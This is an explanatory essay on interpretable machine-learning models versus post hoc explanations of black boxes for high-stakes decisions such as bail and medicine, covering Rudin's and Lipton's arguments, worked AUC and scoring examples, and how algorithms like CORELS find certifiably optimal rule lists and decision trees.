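# Interpretable models or explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions

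## What counts as a black box, an interpretable model and an explanation

Courts, lenders and hospitals use statistical models to predict rearrests, loan defaults and deaths. Some of these models fit on an index card, but people cannot follow how others turn a person's record into a prediction, because they contain many thousands of numbers or belong to a company that keeps them secret. Since about 2016, a large research field has grown around explaining such opaque models after the fact. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and others argue that this is mostly the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions, because a model simple enough to read usually predicts as well. Some critics defend opaque models that come with explanations, while others hold that a model's tested results matter more than whether anyone can read it. The disagreement is partly about words, since writers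 use "interpretable" and "explanation" to mean different things.

### One small table

Here are seven invented defendants, with four features each and one outcome.

| | Age | Prior arrests | Sex | Has a job | New arrest within two years | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 0 | male | no | yes | 2 |
| B | 23 | 2 | female | no | yes | 3 |
| C | 34 | 5 | male | yes | yes | 1 |
| D | 22 | 1 | male | no | no | 2 |
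| E | 47 | 4 | male | no | no | 1 |
| F | 29 | 0 | female | yes | no | 0 |
| G | 52 | 0 | male | yes | no | −1 |

This is tabular data, in which every column means something by itself. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) contrast it with raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is not much use alone.

To train a model, an algorithm takes many rows with the outcome filled in and searches for a formula or set of rules that predicts most of those outcomes correctly. A long enough list of rules could reproduce every training row and still be useless on the next defendant, so analysts hold some rows back and test the model on those. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes two projects from his years as a consultant. One tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, using five years of readings for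 training and the following two for testing. It failed, with too many false alarms. The other aimed to detect chlorine in chemical compounds. Breiman split 30,000 compounds at random, 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and a decision tree reached 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. Splitting by date is usually the harsher test, because the patterns the model learned must still hold in later data. A random split only shows how the model does on more cases from the same source.

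Suppose the seven defendants are held-out rows and the model being tested is a crude points score: one point for being under 25, one for two or more prior arrests, one for having no job, and minus one for being 40 or older. The last column shows each defendant's score. A common measure for such a model is the AUC ("area under the ROC curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Three people had a new arrest and four did not, so there are twelve pairs to compare. B, with 3 points, outranks all four people without a new arrest. A outranks three of them and ties with D, which counts as half, for 3.5. C outranks F and G, ties with E and loses to D, for 2.5. The total is 10 out of 12, an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

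The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a stated risk of 30% is accurate. It also depends on who is in the sample. Adding four more men like G creates twelve new pairs, all of which the model ranks correctly, so the AUC rises to 22 out of 24, or 0.92, even though the model hasn't changed. Rudin and colleagues cite a real example from in vitro fertilisation, where a sample full of obvious cases had inflated a reported AUC.

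The two camps disagree about how much predictive performance one gives up by using the best interpretable model instead of the best black box. Seven people are too few to settle this, because reversing a single pair changes the AUC by 0.08.

### Models people can read, and models they cannot

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, until a leaf gives the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first that applies determines the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. Its rules, in order, predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.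 It predicts no arrest for everybody else. These predictions are correct for everyone in the table above except E, who is 47 and has four prior offences. The defendants are made up, so this is not evidence for the list, but anyone can see in a few seconds which rule produced the prediction for E and argue about whether it should have.

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin and colleagues give one that screens for sleep apnea: 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. A score above 1 is a positive screen. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 31 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, which her doctor can work out without a computer.

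An additive model has one curve per feature and sums their heights:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + …

In an additive model, the curve for age can drop steeply through the twenties and then flatten out, whereas in a linear model each extra year has the same effect. The curve shows how age affects the model's output. Some additive models also include a few terms that combine two features.

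This doesn't work for boosted trees. The model sums the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Any one tree is readable, but defendant A's score is the sum of several hundred leaves. Age may appear in a hundred of the trees, combined with different features each time, so there is no single place to look for its effect. If each tree may use only one feature, all the trees that use age add up to one curve, and the result is an additive model again. A neural network mixes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers in between don't usually stand for anything with a name. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes deep networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

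### Secret or complicated

Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any person to comprehend, or if it is proprietary. A model can meet one condition without the other. A published neural network is too complicated to comprehend, but outsiders at least know which variables it uses and can try to analyze it. Rudin suspects that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, is simple enough to comprehend, because experts designed it by hand and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Outsiders may not even be able to run test cases through a secret model of this kind. Sellers who keep a formula secret also have a reason to make it long, since a rival could easily reverse-engineer a short one. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, publishing it would let people understand it, but disclosure does very little to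 make a neural network understandable.

"Interpretable" is harder to pin down, and Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition. She calls a model interpretable if its makers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For example, they might require that risk never fall as the number of prior arrests rises. For tabular data the constraint is usually sparsity, meaning few features, rules or leaves, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't help with photographs, because a bird classifier that used only five pixels would not be useful. For these, her group builds networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so that the match between a bird's head in the picture and a known sparrow's head is itself a step in the calculation. Even for tabular data, the sparsest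 model is not always the best. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender might prefer several small sub-models, such as one for length of credit history and one for past defaults, to a single very short model.

This flexibility seems right, but if "readable" can mean whatever suits the domain, the claim that some interpretable model is as accurate as the black box becomes hard to refute. Its defenders can always count whichever model did well as readable. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher then at the University of California, San Diego, wanted people to define interpretability before making claims about it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he separates three senses in which a model can be transparent.

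The strictest standard is *simulatability*, which means a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The three-rule list easily meets it. A big decision tree is borderline because it may have thousands of nodes, but the path for any one defendant is a dozen questions long.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. An additive model with forty curves has this property even though few people could compute a prediction from it in their heads. A model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features lacks it, even if the formula is short. Lipton warns against trusting the intuitive meanings too far, since the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

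*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton points out that no type of model is inherently readable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later treated every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, Lipton's other two senses of transparency. This does not seem to hold in every case. A three-term points score over columns labelled V1, V2 and V3 is simulatable because anyone can do the sum, but it is not decomposable because nobody can tell what the terms mean.

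### Explanations after the fact

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's predictions that a separate method produces after training. There are four main kinds.

A feature attribution gives the amount by which each feature raised or lowered one prediction, such as how much defendant A's age raised the predicted risk and how much a clean record lowered it. SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools, produce feature attributions. A surrogate model is a small, readable model that an analyst trains to imitate the black box by predicting its outputs instead of the real outcomes. It may cover all cases or only cases similar to a particular one.

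A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which pixels are relevant but not how the network uses them.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified for the loan". A decision usually has more than one counterfactual, and the same applicant might also have qualified with a better-paid job. Which change is easier depends on the applicant, and the lender knows little about them.

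People argue most about whether explanations are faithful. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, not merely something that correlates with the output. Suppose a black box uses only age, and most of the young people in the data have no job. A surrogate model based on employment could match nearly all of the black box's predictions and still be wrong about how it works.

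Lipton's point that people offer nothing better than post hoc explanations is a problem for anyone who dismisses such explanations altogether. The way someone reaches a decision may well differ from the way they explain it. He counts it as an advantage that post hoc explanations do not reduce predictive performance. He also warns that an explanation tuned to satisfy its audience can be plausible but misleading. His example is admissions, where officials' appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

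### From parole points to explainable AI

People built readable prediction models long before computers could fit them. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men on parole from Illinois prisons. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess sorted 3,000 cases by 21 items, such as type of offence and number of associates, and gave a man one point for each item on which his category had a below-average violation rate. In Rudin's paper the points raise a man's predicted risk, but in the table of Burgess's that Schuessler reprints, they count in his favour. Among the 1,000 men in that table, 1.5% of the 68 with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 with two to four points.

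Burgess also compared his score with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the psychiatrists were right for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, and the score for 86%. For expected violators, the figures were 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists and 51% for the score. The score had to classify every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". The comparison probably favours the score, however, because on Schuessler's account Burgess derived the points from the same records that he then scored. When a researcher later applied a 1938 Illinois table to 1,108 men from the next two years, violation rates were on average about 13 percent below the forecast. Another researcher found that twelve of the items predicted as well as all 21, an early hint that sparse models may lose little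 accuracy.

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers wrote if-then rules by hand for expert systems, which were among the first successful kinds of AI. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) points out that modern rule lists have the same form, but an algorithm learns them from data. According to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), researchers in expert systems once treated interpretable models as a holy grail, but the field then mostly neglected them for two decades.

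Breiman's 2001 paper divided statistical modelling into two cultures. The first assumes that a particular random process produced the data and estimates its parameters; he thought 98% of statisticians belonged to it. The second treats the process as unknown and judges models by their predictive accuracy on test data. Breiman sided with the second and believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. She objects that he was grading CART, his own tree-growing method from 1984, which doesn't search for the best possible tree. She also thinks that "simple" meant little more to him than linear models and CART trees, whereas she includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as additive models. So they could disagree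 about whether simplicity reduces accuracy on the same data, partly because they would be testing different models.

The term "explainable AI", or XAI, dates from about 2016. That August, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals under that name. It wanted models that were easier to explain and still performed well, so that users could understand and appropriately trust them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted publications and found that interest spread through the research community from 2017. They use XAI to cover both transparent models and post hoc methods. Rudin and colleagues reject that usage. They use "XAI" for explaining black boxes and "interpretable machine learning" for models that don't need such explanations.

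DARPA's call included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin noticed that the chart's axes had no units and that it was not based on data. She reprinted it in her paper as an example of the belief she was arguing against, that accurate prediction requires a black box. The paper began as a 2018 workshop piece and was published in full in 2019.

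## The case for using interpretable models from the start

Rudin wrote her 2019 paper against a common practice, in which someone trains a black box for a serious decision and then builds a second model to explain the first. She thinks they should train a model that people can read to begin with. In its strongest form, her argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a decision can cost people their freedom or their health, those who make it need to be able to check how the model arrived at its prediction.
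2. A post hoc explanation is a poor way to check, because it comes from a separate method and may differ from what the black box computes. With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself.
3. On tabular data with meaningful features, a well-built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as the best black box.
4. Building one takes more computing time and more expertise, but this costs less than using a flawed model.
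5. Therefore people should use interpretable models for such decisions, and anyone who wants to use a black box has to show that no interpretable model performs as well.

The case for starting with interpretable models involves three claims that need different support. The first is that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. A single task on which a readable model matches the best black box is enough to prove this, and Rudin gives several. The second is that on tabular data with meaningful features, the loss of accuracy is usually negligible. Supporting this takes many datasets, preferably ones that nobody picked to make a point. The third is that whoever deploys a black box must show that it is needed. Accuracy figures alone can't establish this rule, because equal accuracy is a reason to prefer the readable model only if being able to read it does some good. Someone who thinks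 that black boxes are often slightly more accurate could still want their sellers to prove it each time.

If an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box, even a fairly weak argument for readability is enough to justify choosing it. If the black box would catch ten more dying patients in every thousand, the benefits of being able to read the simpler model have to outweigh missing those ten patients.

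Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. Even there, she thinks black boxes can serve as a baseline for interpretable models to match. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues listed cases where interpretability is probably unnecessary, such as advertising, or outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a person can correct the result. They did not exempt self-driving cars, no matter how reliable, because someone will need to find out why a crash happened.

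Rudin wrote in 2019 that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but that she had not come across one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She has more relevant experience than most people, but it is weak evidence about how often black boxes are needed, because much of that work was on tabular data. She also defines interpretability flexibly, so fewer applications could count as needing a *complete* black box.

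### The chart and the missing comparison

Rudin notes that DARPA's chart had no units or data, and doubts that anyone could draw it honestly. It isn't clear which algorithms would go on it, and comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair to interpretable models. Removing parts from a complex model until it got worse would produce a smooth curve, but nobody builds models for real problems that way.

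All this removes a bad reason for believing in a trade-off, but it doesn't show that there is none. To argue that, Rudin relies on her observation that no algorithm is clearly best on most tabular problems, and that changing the settings of one algorithm often matters more than switching to another. She thinks published results exaggerate the differences, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains and authors tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. That is plausible, but careless tuning can also favor interpretable models, because someone who publishes a new one would like to report that it matches the black box and can do so by tuning the black box badly.

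A recent test counts against her claim. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves, so it ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. The paper treats this as a real loss of accuracy. One study can't refute a claim about what usually happens, but this one shows that "negligible" needs a threshold, and a lender and an intensive care unit would probably choose different ones.

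Rudin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that accuracy almost always suffers as a model becomes sparser, especially when it is already very small. They denied only that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which can take forms other than sparsity. But they also said that healthcare and criminal justice often need sparse models, because practitioners have to memorise them. So the trade-off they concede arises in two of the fields where they most want people to use interpretable models.

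### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin's best-known argument against post hoc explanations is a dilemma. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, so the black box would be unnecessary. If it doesn't match, it is wrong somewhere. When a surrogate model agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, for example, Rudin concludes that a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust the explanations, or therefore the black box.

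The last two steps need more justification. Anyone who can run both the black box and the explanation model can check whether they agree on a particular defendant, and discard the explanation if they don't. Distrusting the explanation also doesn't necessarily mean distrusting the black box, because analysts can measure the black box's accuracy on held-out cases without an explanation.

The more serious problem is that the surrogate may rely on different features even when the two models agree, as in the earlier example of age and employment. In Rudin's version, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race, and a surrogate imitates it fairly well with a rule like "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." It would be a mistake to take that rule as an account of how the model works, and she thinks journalists made this mistake about COMPAS. She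 suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

But a summary can be true without being complete. For example, anyone with access to the black box can check the statement "changing this defendant's age from 19 to 30, and nothing else, lowers the predicted risk by 12 percentage points" by running the model twice. The statement can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about how the model works. So "explanations must be wrong" holds for a surrogate offered as a copy of the whole model, but not for every statement about a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which otherwise repeats Rudin's argument, grants that explanations are sometimes useful, such as when they show that a network misclassified an object because it was using a completely different part of the image.

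*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and compares explanations to idealised models in science, which can give real understanding despite being strictly false. Idealisations work as long as people know where they depart from the truth. An engineer who ignores friction usually has some idea how much difference it would make, but a judge reading a surrogate's rule has no idea how far it departs from the model it explains. The paper also points out that interpretable models are simplifications too, but they simplify the world, whereas a surrogate simplifies another model. The three-rule list from Broward County may give wrong predictions about who will be arrested, but a reader can always see which rule produced them.

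*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, argues against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Researchers keep finding counterexamples showing that particular explanation methods are not strictly faithful, and the paper predicts that every method will fail such a test. It seems more useful to ask how unfaithful an explanation is, and for which people.

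An explanation may be true but too incomplete to act on. Rudin and colleagues compare saliency maps to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard but won't say how, so the buyer can't dispute the price. An explanation also gives the user a second model to troubleshoot, because if it looks odd, either the explanation or the black box may be at fault.

### Facts the model lacks, and mistakes in the facts it has

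A judge often knows things that are not in the database, such as that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests. Rudin argues that the judge can't sensibly combine such a fact with a score from a black box, because it is unclear what the score already includes. The COMPAS score, for example, does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

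A published list of inputs would fix that problem, even if the formula stayed secret. Defendant A in the table of invented defendants shows what readability adds. A is 19, has no job and scores 2 on the crude points score. If the judge learns that A starts work on Monday, she can remove the point for having no job and get 1, whereas with a black box she would need someone to run the model again. If she learns instead that A's offence was unusually violent, the points score has no line for that. She can use the one point for unemployment as a yardstick, which a black box wouldn't give her, but she still has to guess how many points violence deserves. If young defendants commit more of the violent offences, the point for being under 25 may already include some of the points she would add for violence. A readable model therefore makes her adjustment better informed without making it accurate.

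Rudin's next argument is about typing errors. COMPAS can require more than 130 entries. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

or about 73%. With five entries it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Two people with identical histories could then get different bail decisions by chance, which Rudin describes as a kind of procedural unfairness.

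The 1% rate is an assumption, and the calculation counts forms with mistakes rather than wrong predictions. Many of the entries in a formula with 130 inputs may barely affect the result, while each entry in a short model matters a lot. Defendant B is 23 with two prior arrests, so the Broward County rule list predicts an arrest. If a clerk types 32 instead of 23, the list predicts no arrest. But B's lawyer would have only three facts to check and a good chance of noticing the mistake.

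This argument also counts more against long forms than against black boxes. With five inputs, 5% of forms would contain a mistake whether the model was boosted trees or a scoring system. Burgess's parole score, which anyone could add up by hand, used 21 items, so about 19% of its forms would contain a mistake.

### The New York power grid

Rudin came to interpretable models through a project for Con Edison, New York City's power company, which began working with Columbia University in 2004 to predict failures in the grid. One task was to rank manholes by their risk of fires and explosions. The raw data was poor, according to *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012). Much of it consisted of trouble tickets, the shorthand notes that dispatchers take during an incident, and at least 5% of Manhattan's low-voltage cables dated from before 1930. The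 team tested its models partly on events that happened after it made its predictions.

Rudin reported in 2019 that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data produced much larger gains. The team corrected problems in the dataset and discovered that some of its own assumptions about how the data arose were false. Its most accurate models were sparse and used features developed over several such rounds. According to the 2012 paper, readability helped because engineers who understood the features could troubleshoot the model and suggest extensions.

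Rudin has told this story several times, and the accounts differ on how well the black boxes performed. In 2025, she wrote that boosting and other complex methods gave no improvement over logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of her keynote at an analytics conference that year, describes the black boxes as highly accurate but impossible for engineers to understand. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she calls her first attempt with a black box "a disaster" that recommended senseless repairs, and says the readable models ended up far more accurate.

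These versions can all be true, since a model may do well on test data and still recommend some absurd repairs. But the big improvement seems to come from comparing a readable model trained on repaired data with a black box trained on the original data. Measuring how much of it came from the final model being readable would require retraining the black box on the repaired data, and Rudin's 2019 account gives no figure for that. The project is good evidence for reading *some* model while the data still need repair. After that, a team could train boosted trees on the cleaned table and deploy them.

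Post hoc explanations can sometimes reveal bad data too. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. She says an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this. If so, the advantage of interpretable models here is a matter of degree.

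### How the case has changed since 2019

Rudin and colleagues summarized the case in five principles in 2021. Two restate the definition of an interpretable model and the advice to use one for high-stakes decisions "if possible". A third says that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust, because someone who reads a model may find good reason to distrust it. A fourth says that analysts should expect to revise their measures of both performance and interpretability as they learn about a problem. The boldest says that interpretability often improves accuracy, so analysts generally don't have to choose between the two. Rudin and colleagues extended this claim to images and even to a hypothetical robotic surgeon, which they saw no reason to think would be worse for being interpretable, though success on image benchmarks is thin evidence for the claim about surgery.

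By 2025, Rudin was tying the claim to noise, where people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two defendants may match in every column, yet only one is arrested again. A picture of a chair, by contrast, always contains a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where there is little noise, but argues that they can't gain much where there is a lot. This boundary is clearer than "structured data with meaningful features", and researchers can test it. She also told AIhub that nobody currently knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them.

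Her standard for a simple model also seems to have shifted, though her statements about it are compatible. In 2021 she and her co-authors wrote that it is often hard to beat logistic regression on tabular data, and in 2025 she wrote that additive models predict far better than linear ones. The earlier statement assumed some preparation of the data, such as replacing age with yes-or-no columns for age bands. A linear model can then give each band its own weight and follow a curve in steps, much like an additive model.

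In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) agree that interpretability should come first in medicine, but warn that scores doctors can work out by hand may lack accuracy on complex data. They recommend, among other things, models that compare patients using a separate similarity measure for each group of related genes. In one study they describe, such a model used far fewer features than methods like random forests, which combine many decision trees, and predicted tumour volume at least as accurately. A biologist can see which groups of genes matter but could not work through a prediction by hand, so the model is much less readable than a three-rule list.

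In her 2026 keynote, Rudin described a case from breast cancer screening. According to INFORMS, her team studied a widely used black box that predicts cancer risk from mammograms years in advance, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They then built a much simpler model based on that asymmetry, and it performed "nearly as well". INFORMS gives no figures, so it's unclear how many more cancers, if any, the simpler model would miss. The black box also came first in this case, and the team learned what to put in the simpler model by working out what the black box was doing.

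## How optimal decision trees and rule lists are found

Rudin's argument requires that an accurate, readable model exists and that someone can find it. For decision trees and rule lists, this can mean searching billions of candidates, which computers were too slow to do for decades. CART and C4.5, a similar algorithm from 1993, therefore build a tree one question at a time. Newer algorithms, several of which Rudin helped to develop, find the best small tree or rule list for a set of training data and prove that no other does better.

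### Why one question at a time can fail

CART and C4.5 are *greedy*, meaning they choose each split without considering what later splits could achieve. They try every feature, pick the one that best separates the two outcomes, divide the data in two, and repeat this within each part until they meet a stopping rule. They may prune branches afterwards, but they never go back to replace the first split.

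One common measure of separation is entropy. For a group in which a share p has the outcome, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even mix and 0 if everyone has the same outcome. The algorithm picks the split that gives the lowest average entropy, weighted by the size of the two groups.

In an invented example of 400 patients and two drugs, 100 patients take both drugs, 100 take neither, and 100 take each drug alone. Patients have a bad reaction if they take exactly one of the two, a pattern called exclusive-or. Half of the patients on the first drug react, and so do half of those not on it, so splitting on the first drug leaves the entropy at 1. The same is true of the second drug. The table also records which of two clinics each patient attended, and by chance 52% of the 200 patients at one clinic reacted, compared with 48% at the other. Splitting on the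 clinic lowers the entropy to 0.9988, so a greedy algorithm puts the clinic at the top of the tree.

If limited to two questions per patient, the greedy tree gets 48% of the patients wrong, whereas a tree that splits on the first drug and then the second gets none wrong. Without that limit, the greedy tree has to split on both drugs separately for each clinic, so it has eight leaves when four would be enough.

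Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, say that greedy trees perform remarkably well in practice, although in theory they can be arbitrarily larger than the best tree. Rudin thinks that a greedy method might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. She points out that when a greedy tree predicts badly, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm missed a good small tree or none existed. A poor result from a greedy method such as CART is therefore weak evidence that readable models are less accurate.

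### The price of a rule

To search for the best model, one first has to say what "best" means. Rudin's answer is the model that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree. The constant λ (lambda) is the price of one more rule, in units of error. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 people, an extra rule costs as much as ten mistakes, so it has to correct at least ten errors to be worth adding. A list with three rules and 340 errors scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that brought the errors down to 332 would raise the score to 0.372, so the shorter list wins. If it brought them down to 325, the score would be 0.365 and the longer list would win.

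The penalty for each rule also limits how long the best list can be. Predicting the more common outcome for everybody uses no rules and is wrong for at most half the people, so it scores at most 0.5. A list of more than 50 rules would score above 0.5 even if it made no mistakes.

### How CORELS searches

CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule list from Broward County, finds the rule list with the lowest score. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) started with 6,907 people and 13 yes-or-no features, such as being aged 18 to 20. Their software combined these features into about 122 candidate conditions with at most two parts each, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are about 25 billion ways to order up to five of these conditions, which a laptop would take nine hours to check, and 5 × 10²⁰ ways to order up to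 ten, which would take 21 million years.

CORELS builds rule lists from the top down. It starts with an empty list, makes a one-rule list from each candidate condition, then extends each of those lists with a second rule, and so on. Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the people it applies to. People not yet covered by a rule get a default prediction.

The search is feasible because a bad start can never be repaired. Rules added later cannot change the predictions for people whom earlier rules already cover, so any errors among those people are permanent. The score of any list that begins with a given set of rules is therefore at least

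(errors among people already covered) ÷ (everyone) + λ × (rules so far)

Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.37 on 1,000 people, with λ = 0.01, and two opening rules together misclassify 360 people. The lower bound is 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS discards this opening and every list that begins with it. With 122 conditions, that removes 120 lists of three rules, 14,280 of four rules and nearly 1.7 million of five. If the two rules had misclassified 345 people, the bound would be 0.365, which is below 0.37. But any longer list would add at least one rule, raising the bound to at least 0.375, so CORELS could still discard the extensions.

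Other bounds reduce the search further. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so only the better order needs extending. Another bound counts unavoidable errors. If 30 people have identical features and 12 of them were arrested, any model must get at least 12 wrong, because it has to make the same prediction for all 30. CORELS adds such errors to the lower bound before it has chosen a rule for those people. This bound helped most on the Broward County data. Without it, the search ran out of memory after two hours, at around 250 gigabytes, and never finished.

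Each step also has to be fast, so CORELS stores every condition as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per person. For seven invented defendants, A to G, the condition "more than three prior arrests" is 0010100, because only C and E meet it. The rule for young men has already covered A, and the rule for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors has covered B, so the string for those not yet covered is 0011111. The computer keeps a one wherever both strings have a one, which gives 0010100, so the new rule covers two people. Comparing this result in the same way with the outcomes, 1110000, where a one means the person was arrested, gives 0010000. Only one of the two was arrested, so the rule makes one error. A processor can compare the digits for dozens of people in a single operation.

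When no partial lists are left to extend, CORELS has either evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. Angelino and colleagues call this a certificate of optimality. On the Broward County data, CORELS found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to prove it was optimal, after evaluating 28 million partial lists. They estimate that a computer from 1984, the year of CART, would have needed 13.5 days.

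A smaller penalty per rule, λ, makes the search much harder because longer lists could still be the best. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS on 29,595 police stops in New York to predict whether officers would find a weapon, and measured average times for three values of λ.

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
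| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

### The three-rule list

In short form, the list that Rudin printed is:

1. Male and aged 18 to 20: arrest
2. Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest
3. More than three prior offences: arrest
4. Everyone else: no arrest

A man of 22 with five prior offences is too old for the first rule and has too many priors for the second, but the third applies, so the list predicts an arrest. A woman of 20 with three prior offences meets none of the three conditions, so the list predicts no arrest. On her 21st birthday the second rule starts to apply and the prediction changes, although nobody would think that turning 21 made her more dangerous. The model is crude, but readers can easily discover flaws like this one from its rules.

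The certificate of optimality shows only that no list built from those 122 conditions scores better on the training data at the chosen λ. It doesn't show that the list predicts well for new people, or that a different way of dividing up age wouldn't do better. Angelino and colleagues trained on ten overlapping samples of the data and got three rules in most of them but four in some, with slightly different age bands from the printed list.

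The CORELS lists were right for 66.5% of people held out from training, about as often as COMPAS. Predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right for 54%. There was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and the other algorithms tested, which included random forests, boosting, CART and C4.5. Most of these ran with default settings, so careful tuning might have produced a gap. Since CART did as well as CORELS, the certificate of optimality did not bring extra accuracy on this dataset. It does show that a better score would require different conditions, a different λ or a different kind of model.

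### From lists to trees

A tree can branch in both directions, so there are far more trees than lists of the same depth. The fastest exact methods rely on the fact that once a tree has split the data, the best way to continue on the left doesn't depend on what happens on the right. The lowest possible score for a group of people is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

- the cost of stopping, which is the group's errors divided by the total number of people, plus λ for one leaf
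- the cost of splitting, which is the lowest score for one half plus the lowest score for the other, using whichever feature makes this sum smallest

The same calculation then applies to each half, until the tree reaches its depth limit. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming.

The algorithm solves the drug example easily. With λ = 0.01, stopping at the top gives a penalized error of 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. Splitting on the first drug gives two groups of 200. Stopping at either group would add 100/400 + 0.01 = 0.26, but splitting it on the second drug produces two leaves without errors and adds only 0.02. The whole tree therefore has a penalized error of 0.04, compared with 0.50 for a tree with the clinic at the top and at most two questions. The algorithm chooses the first drug because it evaluates a split by the best tree that can follow it, whereas a greedy algorithm evaluates only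 the immediate improvement.

Two shortcuts avoid most of the computation. The patients who take the first drug and attend the north clinic are the same people whichever question comes first, so the algorithm solves that group once and stores the answer. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on each group's score and drops a split as soon as its lower bound exceeds another split's upper bound. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes a related rule in an algorithm called Branches, which stops splitting a group when its errors add no more to the score than the penalty for a split. With 400 patients and a penalty of 0.01 per split, a group with four errors or fewer is never worth splitting.

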